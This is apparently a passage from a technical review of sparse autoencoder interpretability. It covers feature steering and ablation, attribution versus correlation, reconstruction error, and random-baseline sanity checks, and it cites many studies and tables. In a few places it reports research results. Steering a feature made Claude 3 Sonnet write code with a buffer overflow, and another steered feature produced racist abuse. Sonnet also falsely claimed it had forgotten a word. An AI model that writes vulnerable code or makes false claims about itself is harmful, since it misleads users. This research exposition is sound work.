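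Software can check whether a character is Arabic but not whether a passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples in which their Golden Gate Bridge feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Where the feature was strongly active, nearly all the passages referred to the bridge. It was also active, more weakly, on passages about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. As a rough check on sensitivity, they gave the model under study the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activity of any feature in each one. They chose the bridge and three other features for this test because their meanings were straightforward, so the results show that such features exist but not how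 common they are.

To test a feature's influence, the researchers split the activation at every token into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They set the feature to a chosen value in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers. Keeping the error matters because the reconstruction captured as little as 65 per cent of the variance, so dropping the error would have changed far more than one feature.

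When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to security vulnerabilities in code. They fixed it at five times its maximum while the model wrote a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text needs 14 bytes in C, 13 for its characters and one to mark the end. The model's code normally reserves 14 bytes and releases them afterwards. With the feature turned up, the code reserved only 13, which creates a buffer overflow (a common kind of security hole), and never released them.

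This shows that the feature can make the model write vulnerable code. When Sonnet writes vulnerable code on its own, the cause may be something else, and the feature may mainly detect vulnerabilities in code the model is reading. To find out, researchers would need to collect cases where the model makes such mistakes without intervention, then check whether the feature was active beforehand and whether removing it prevents the mistake.

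### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Both tests start from a feature that a researcher has already chosen. But to explain a behaviour, the researcher has to find which active features matter for it, and in Sonnet a few hundred can be active on a single token. The most active ones are the obvious place to look.

Templeton and colleagues tried this on the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". To do so it has to connect Bryant, who played for the Los Angeles Lakers, with California, and California with its capital. They measured how much each feature favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany", which was the model's most likely wrong answer among capitals. The attribution of feature $i$ is

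$$A_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the score the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The product $f_i(x)\,d_i$ is what the feature adds to the activation, and the gradient measures how much a small change in the activation would move the difference between the two scores. A feature with an activity of 20 in a direction where the slope is 0.01 gets an attribution of 0.2. One with an activity of only 2, where the slope is 0.5, gets 1. Activity is just one of the two factors, so a very active feature can have almost no effect.

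They then ablated each active feature in turn. The five with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Most of the interesting features ranked low by activity, with the Lakers feature 70th and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attributions. Across this prompt and a simpler one about a man who wants to be alone, ablation effects correlated at 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activity.

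When the text asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect if they had helped identify the state in the earlier question and did not merely accompany any mention of Bryant.

Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer as the baseline, the method sometimes picked out features about trivia questions or places in general, which they suspected of steering the model towards naming some city, but not a particular one. On some other prompts it found mostly features that described the input or the coming output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspected that the relevant computation for those prompts happened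 in earlier or later layers than the one they studied.

The ablations show which features the model's output depended on, which answers the second of the five questions for one prompt. They do not show how the model got from one feature to another. The experiment could not test whether the five features form a chain from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and Sacramento, because all five come from the same layer. Ablating the Lakers feature leaves the California feature at that layer unchanged, since earlier layers have already computed both.

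### Why accompanying a behaviour is not the same as affecting it

In many studies, researchers look for features whose activity rises and falls with a behaviour across prompts, then steer or ablate those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that how closely a feature's activity tracks a behaviour cannot in general predict the effect of steering or ablating it.

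In Guo and colleagues' opening example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that relates features to outputs across many prompts had selected 39 features for naming a country's language. Ablating the feature it ranked first changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have done better, and no other case qualified. The example therefore illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

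The general argument is that data from natural prompts show how the output varies among the activations those prompts produce, while an intervention may create an activation that none of them produce. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. One prompt produces the activation (1, 0) and an output of 2, and another produces (3, 0) and an output of 6. The output might be twice the first number, or twice the first plus five times the second. Both rules fit the data, but if an experimenter adds 1 to the second number, the output stays the same under the first rule and rises by 5 under the second.

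The proof does this for any model and any set of prompts that leaves some direction unexplored. Let $F(x)$ be the output for activation $x$, let $x_1$ be one of the observed activations, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. For any number $t$, define

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F_t$ and $F$ produce identical data, and any correlation, probe or ranking computed from those data is the same for both. But a push of length $\varepsilon$ along $v$ changes the output by $\varepsilon t$ more under $F_t$ than under $F$. Since $t$ can be any real number, the data are compatible with every possible effect of that push.

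The argument applies only to what a researcher can infer from data alone. Someone with access to the model can compute the gradient, which is different for $F$ and $F_t$. The argument also requires a direction that the data leave unexplored. Guo and colleagues' experiments left many such directions, because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences can cover at most ten directions in a space with thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering push fell outside those ten. A study of millions of varied passages would leave far fewer directions unexplored, and the theorem might then have little force.

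Even without gaps, a feature's activity can also predict the output without affecting it. Suppose that features A and B nearly always occur together and that the output depends only on B. A's activity then predicts the output almost perfectly, but changing A alone has no effect. Guo and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the two are always equal. A probe that reads only A predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. Given enough prompts where A and B differ, a researcher can separate their effects by analysing both together, but a score that looks at one feature at a time will still attribute B's effect to A.

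The paper tested how much this matters in practice on four models, each with a published autoencoder, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. It ablated features one at a time and checked whether each method had correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely. The probe was a regression that predicted the answer's log probability from the feature's direction at the final token.

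| Model | Gradient: correct direction | Final-token probe: correct direction | Features whose ablation the final-token probe cannot register | Whole-prompt probe: opposite sign to attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 45% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 53% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 9% | 17% |

The probe's 17 to 35 per cent is worse than chance, but this comparison is harsh on the probe because many features are never active at the final token. The probe predicts that ablating those features will change nothing, and Guo and colleagues count that as a miss. They also tried probes that average over the whole prompt, which removed nearly all of these misses. The last column shows that these probes still often had the opposite sign to the attribution, in about half of cases on the two Gemma models. This seems a fairer measure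 of how badly association can mislead. The Llama figures rest on few features.

Attribution also did better at choosing features. Each method was used to pick sets of up to ten features, which were then ablated on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was too uncertain to show that attribution was better.

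Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but the best-known demonstrations of steering use large ones. The gradient's estimate was almost exact for pushes of a quarter of a standard deviation, and it still nearly always had the right sign for a push equal to a feature's maximum activity. Templeton and colleagues steered their unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum. At that strength, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for 65 to 74 per cent of the features from the statistical method's lists, so researchers have to measure the effect of such a push directly.

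Activity and effect may not match because features have different roles. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly register something about the input from those that mainly affect the output, and proposes a way to find the second kind. A feature that only registers its input may still contribute to an answer through later computation, as the Lakers feature probably did, but a description of the text that activates it will not show that contribution.

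### What successful steering leaves open

Zhao describes successful ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and successful steering as evidence that its direction is sufficient in a given context. Steering may bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate the feature.

Steering can also require values outside a feature's normal range, which adds to the problem. Bricken and colleagues got Arabic script by fixing their feature at a value that occurs in real text. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active along with several related ones, so changing it alone has less effect. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They also sometimes set features to negative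 values, which the encoder can never output. When they turned a feature for hatred and slurs up to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They warned that this did not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation.

Steering can lead a model to the right answer without directly setting the internal state it normally works from. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example using function vectors, which trigger a task when added to a model's activations. The model in the experiment holds the current state of a multi-step calculation in a known 16-dimensional subspace. Editing that subspace directly moved the model to the intended next state 80 per cent of the time, and steering with a function vector did so on 64 per cent of new examples. The steering push was more than twice as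 large as the direct edit, pointed in a quite different direction (a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction), and had at most 13 per cent of its squared length inside the subspace. The experiment used function vectors and not autoencoder features, but steering along any direction could produce the right answer without directly setting the state the model normally uses.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a more general reason for caution. An interchange intervention is activation patching with a value taken from another real input. If the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts, the experimenter can also control the model this way. But successfully steering a model does not show that an explanation would pass this test, because steering can change the output by pushing along a direction whose value is the same for every possible input. The model cannot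 be using such a direction to tell one input from another.

Two features can also lead to the same result. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Turning up a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer. Both interventions correct the false claim, but they don't show what caused it.

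### The case for treating steering as evidence

Steering is still an experiment on the model, and its result could easily have contradicted the label. Templeton and colleagues interpreted each feature from the text that activates it, then intervened on prompts where it was inactive. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature had no connection with how the model represents the bridge, turning it up would most likely have produced gibberish or text on some other topic, but the model wrote about the bridge.

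The evidence that a feature matters is stronger when raising and lowering it have opposite effects. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to errors in computer code. On a correct program, setting it to three times its maximum activation made the model produce a false error message. On a program with a misspelt variable, setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output the program would have produced without the mistake. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain both results.

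They also tested whether cruder directions would steer the model as well. For seven features that had steered it successfully, they built an alternative direction by taking the average activation on a few examples of the concept and subtracting the average on a few unrelated examples. The alternative worked about equally well in two cases and failed to steer the model usefully in the other five. The comparison was informal, and more examples might have improved the alternatives, but it suggests that a large change to the activations in roughly the right direction is often not enough to steer the model usefully.

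Steering can also detect features that single ablations miss. For example, two features might both support an answer whose score is their sum, capped at 1. If both have the value 1, removing either leaves the score at 1, so each looks irrelevant. Attribution also gives zero for both, because a small change in either makes no difference. Removing both lowers the score to 0. On a prompt where neither is active, steering with either one raises the score from 0 to 1.

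A large dictionary is likely to split many concepts across several features, so removing one feature may change little even if the model relies heavily on the group. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest of the Sonnet autoencoders corresponds to two features in the next size and eleven in the largest. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, used steering for this reason. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour already tied to it. The paper concludes that ablation understates what a feature does, but acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range and that the steering strength was set by convention.

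If ablating a feature doesn't change the model's behaviour, the feature may have backups, or the model may not have been using it. Steering with the feature can succeed in either case. Ablating the feature together with its possible backups would help to decide, although the effect of ablating a group is harder to predict than that of ablating a single feature. When Guo and colleagues ablated ten features at once on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, "Italian" became less likely, although the sum of the separate estimates had predicted an increase.

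An addition feature in Sonnet shows how much the different tests can establish together. It is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers, and on the name of a second function that only calls the first, but stays inactive if the first function multiplies. When the model has to work out the result of code that adds, the feature is among the ten with the strongest attributions, which is evidence that it contributes in normal operation. Templeton and colleagues then gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is more evidence than most features have, and it supports the claim that the model uses the feature to represent which operation the code performs. None of these tests examined the parts of the model that read the feature, so they don't explain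 how the model gets from there to the number 3.

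## Reconstruction error and comparisons with random features

When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, they added the reconstruction error back to the activation, so the later layers still received everything the autoencoder had missed. An explanation that only lists features leaves this error out, so anyone who offers one has to show that the behaviour does not depend on the error.

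### Two measures of the missing part

The usual measure is explained variance. With $\bar{x}$ as the average activation, and averages taken over many tokens, it is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect.

The other measure is how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Because a raw rise is hard to interpret, many papers divide it by the rise from replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.00, 12.00 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18, compared with 10 for zeros, so it "recovers" 98.2 per cent of the loss. But since $e^{-0.18}$ is about 0.84, the model now typically gives the correct token 16 per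 cent less probability.

The losses in this example are invented, but 98.2 per cent is a real score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* for an autoencoder with 16 million features that they trained on GPT-4. They distrusted the number because zeroing an activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They instead estimated how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place, and found that it was 10 per cent of what GPT-4 had used. The same autoencoder therefore falls 1.8 per cent short of a perfect score on the first scale and 90 per cent short on the second. The second scale is harsh because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute.

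A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still lose the information a behaviour depends on. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, one for the topic, with a standard deviation of 10, and one for whether the sentence is negated, with a standard deviation of 1. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the topic explains about 99 per cent of the variance, but it loses the information needed to answer yes or no if that answer depends only on negation. An autoencoder that reconstructs only the negation explains about 1 per cent of the variance and preserves the behaviour.

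The rise in loss is a better guide because it depends on what the later layers use, but it is an average over all text. If a reconstruction adds 5 to the loss on one token in a thousand and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.005, which few people would notice, even though the probability of the right answer on those tokens has fallen by a factor of about 150. To measure how much of a particular behaviour a set of features leaves out, a researcher has to substitute the reconstruction on prompts that show the behaviour.

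The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Wes Gurnee found reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, and called the errors pathological. Other researchers later replaced the random changes with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another, and the difference disappeared. Reconstruction errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, and random changes, which do less harm, seem to have been a poor baseline.

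### Do larger dictionaries close the gap?

In 2024 the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one middle layer of the model, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so adding features did not guarantee more usable ones. Templeton and colleagues thought that the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with their methods would take more compute than training the model had.

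Gao and colleagues, who first released their paper in the same year, measured how the error shrinks as autoencoders get more compute. With $C$ as the compute spent on the autoencoder, in units of GPT-4's own training compute, the unexplained share of the variance followed

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

The second term shrinks as $C$ grows, but the 0.09 is constant. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still leave 0.09 + 0.056, or about 15 per cent, unexplained. Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for autoencoders trained until they stop improving, with a fixed number of active features per token. By that formula, even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20 per cent unexplained with 32 active features and 16 per cent with 512. The two formulas give different values for the minimum error, so neither value is very reliable,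 but including a minimum clearly improved the fit. Gao and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that activations might contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise.

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction errors of published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the original activation to the error vector captured between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. Predicting only the error's size was easier, and captured 70 to 95 per cent of the variance. Large autoencoders failed mostly on the same tokens as small ones.

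We would expect linearly predictable error if the autoencoder were missing whole directions. A feature it had not learned would add a fixed direction to the error, in proportion to the feature's strength, and a linear map can predict that contribution from the activation. The linearly predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was the same. In some other layers it fell slightly.

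The constant, unpredictable part of the error does not appear to consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one trained on this part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A stronger encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly reduced this part. Some of it may come from the autoencoder's mistakes rather than from anything the language model represents. It still can't be dismissed as noise, because restoring either part of the error reversed some of the increase in the model's loss, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

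Later autoencoders for open models explain more than the ones for Sonnet did. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached 85 and 89 per cent at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and 81 per cent in the middle of Llama-3-8B, with 160 features active per token. These models are much smaller than Sonnet or GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the figures are not a clean measure of progress.

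A lower reconstruction error does not always make an autoencoder better. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

### Seventy-one per cent of the variance, 7 per cent of the features

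Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four current designs of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones.

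In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. Three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, if a feature counts as found when its cosine similarity with some learned direction is above 0.8. The fourth design, the top-k autoencoder (TopK), found 99.9 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active features leaves fewer other decompositions for training to settle on.

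The second version was more realistic, with feature frequencies that ranged from about once in 16 activations to once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 43 per cent.

The recovered features were nearly all among the most frequent, which helps to explain how both numbers can be true. If they were exactly the most frequent ones, the 7 to 9 per cent would account for 50 to 59 per cent of all feature activations, and TopK's 43 per cent would account for nearly 99 per cent. The features TopK missed are hardly ever active, which could be said in its defence, but missing features may be the ones that matter when a behaviour depends on something rare, such as how a model responds to an unusual kind of request. The four designs also had the same explained variance, so nobody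 could use it to tell the design that found 1,376 features from the ones that found fewer than 300.

The test may be too hard because its artificial features overlap more than they would in a real model's space. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the test is too easy in another respect, because its features occur independently and real ones do not. They also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark with correlated features. BatchTopK, set to 20 active features, explained 80 per cent of the variance there, but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned direction was only 0.32. TopK explained 90 per cent, with an average similarity of 0.64. Designs that reconstructed better on this benchmark also tended to recover features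 better, so explained variance can help to rank autoencoders, even though a high score does not mean that an autoencoder has found the features.

An indirect check on real models is to train the same autoencoder twice. If training finds the model's own features, both runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting point of an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. About 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. They recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of what the model uses.

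### Freezing parts of the autoencoder at random values

The other half of Korznikov and colleagues' paper concerns real models. They reasoned that if a score is evidence of learned features, an autoencoder that is barely allowed to learn any should do much worse on it. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature's direction is a random vector that never changes. The encoder still learns.
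- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random, while the activation thresholds and the directions still learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but only as long as their cosine similarity with the random starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

They compared these on explained variance and on three tests of usefulness. To test interpretability, they had one language model write a label for each feature and another use the label to predict which passages would activate it, where guessing would score 0.5. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured its accuracy. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

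In the headline comparison, the frozen versions scored close to the fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, no single frozen baseline achieved all three scores, as the full results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

| BatchTopK autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
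|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on causal editing from the soft-frozen one. The causal editing score averages two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. On that reading, the decoder with truly random directions barely works for editing, while the trained one works. At the other two layers tested, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, every version, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the trained autoencoders there because none can make the edit.

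The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, and also the least random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can choose freely. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with whatever direction is useful, nearly thirty times the typical similarity between random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of such a decoder containing a direction within 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, but this rules out only a close match. A better argument for their view is that tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.69, while causal editing fell only to 0.68. They also noticed that after 5 per cent of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, an ordinary autoencoder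 had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end.

With three training runs per version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is only weak evidence that the versions perform equally well. The probing benchmark is also imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested one autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds and calculated that two single-feature probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful, and the headline gap of 0.03 is smaller than that.

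Chanin found worse problems with two other measures in the same benchmark suite. Their scores tended to fall as an autoencoder trained, as if an untrained one were better. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish between similar autoencoders, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. So reconstruction is the field's most repeatable measure, even though it did not detect missing features in the synthetic test.

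### What a random baseline can prove

If an autoencoder with random directions gets nearly the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that training found meaningful directions. Nor does it show that the trained directions are meaningless, because the test may be too crude to distinguish even excellent directions from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar point, describing their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

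The results also depend on which part of the autoencoder was random. Shi and colleagues point out that these controls leave the thresholds and one of the two matrices free to learn. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and the interpretability and probing scores depend only on that. The high scores therefore show that features can get good labels even when their directions are arbitrary. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a label as a description of what a feature does to the model, because the feature's direction determines its effect. When the encoder was frozen instead, making the activation patterns random, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so the interpretability score does depend on whether activation patterns are learned.

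Trained dictionaries and those with a frozen decoder differ more clearly on tests that depend more on the directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on a well-studied circuit that identifies which of two named people received something. Controlling the circuit through a few features worked markedly worse with a frozen decoder than with trained dictionaries.

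In late 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* reported clear differences between trained and random features in other settings, including matching knowledge-graph terms and matching terms in different languages. The study replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of features (131,072) and about the same average number active, and gave rare features the same extra weight. The random version did worse than the plain activations in every comparison, so sparsity and weighting could not account for the trained version's success. The two encoders were not perfectly matched, since 11 per cent of the random features never fired on the calibration sample.

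*SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns descriptions of clinical trials, checked labels by scoring each feature on passages written to fit a different feature's name. Trained features passed only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, while neurons and random directions passed 36 to 66 per cent because they are active on almost any text. Without this check, the random directions would have looked much better than they were.

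Frozen decoders also serve as a control. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study using image data, matches features between separately trained autoencoders. It also matches them to features in five frozen-decoder autoencoders in each setting, to find out how often a pair would pass the test without a learned counterpart.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

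One can also randomise the language model and train the autoencoder normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in one of these they kept the trained token vectors. In another version they used the model before any training. None of these networks can predict text, so their features can't reflect anything learned about language, except in the version with trained token vectors.

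In the larger models, labels for the random networks' features predicted their activity about as well as labels for the trained network's features did. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and label scores fell close to chance.

The control suggests that the scores can come from features that respond to individual words. In a random network, each token still has a consistent vector, and the random layers scramble it without erasing the information it carries. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the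 random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Label accuracy scores do not measure this difference in what the features are about.

Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may have described the random networks faithfully, since those networks pass on the structure of their input, which is a simple form of computation. But the result shows that a good average label score is not enough to conclude that the features reflect something the model learned. The rise in loss from using the reconstruction could not help with this comparison, because a random network's loss is very high with or without it.

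In earlier experiments, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and other researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as models grew. For chess, they suggest that useful concepts such as a fork need not be rare in the way that most words are, so a random network would not pass them on as sparse features. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the result but attributed part of it to the labelling procedure. This account is second-hand, but it fits the finding about single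 tokens.

### A certificate for reconstructions

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a formal test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of a model's predictions, in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*. The test is whether one can use the reconstruction to prove a limit on the original model's loss. It doesn't assess whether the features mean anything.

They first run the autoencoder on a calibration set and note every feature that appears. Then they restrict it to those features, put its reconstruction into the model and measure the loss on new text. If $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss and $R(h)$ the loss with the restricted reconstruction, they prove that

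$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that the unrestricted reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature missing from the calibration set, and $\Delta$ is the largest change in loss that a missing feature could cause. Further terms allow for the limited test data and shrink as the data grow. The certificate counts as informative if the total is below the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

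The next table gives the terms, in bits, for several layers of Llama-3-8B, without the allowance for limited data. Because of rounding, the entries can add up to slightly more or less than the sums shown. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction stayed the same when the unrestricted reconstruction replaced the activation.

| Layer | $R(h)$ | $\epsilon$ | $\Delta\,\eta$ | Total | Same top prediction |
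|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 0.21 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67% |

Layers 4 to 16 cannot pass with any amount of test data, but layers 20 and above can. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also passed at the layers tested.

The certificate's test is very easy to pass, though. At layer 20, a reconstruction can pass even if it changes the model's top prediction on almost two-thirds of tokens. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits, and $R(h)$ is roughly that plus $\epsilon$, so the total is about $5.29 + 2\epsilon$. Leaving aside the small last term, this stays below 16.97 as long as $\epsilon$ is below about 5.8 bits. A reconstruction could therefore divide the typical probability of the correct token by more than 50 and still pass.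 Failing the test is strong evidence against a reconstruction, but passing it is only weak evidence that the features are enough to explain a behaviour.

The measurements behind the certificate are more useful than the verdict. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the real and reconstructed activations at each layer after the substitution to see whether errors grew through the model. In Llama-3-8B, errors introduced in early layers grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced in late layers started smaller and barely grew. An early layer's explained variance can therefore look acceptable even when the errors further on are severe. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so the pattern does not hold for every model. Some of the error in Llama may also come from the test itself, which kept only the 64 strongest features per token, whether or not the autoencoder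 had been trained that way.

They also shuffled which feature each value belonged to, without changing the values. The loss rose substantially in all three models, so the match between values and learned directions matters for preserving predictions. They note that a dictionary whose features meant nothing to a human reader could give the same result.

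## Whether labels say what features respond to and do

Reconstruction scores do not depend on the features' labels, but readers rely on those labels whenever a paper reports, for example, that a deception feature was active on a prompt.

### How a model writes and scores a label

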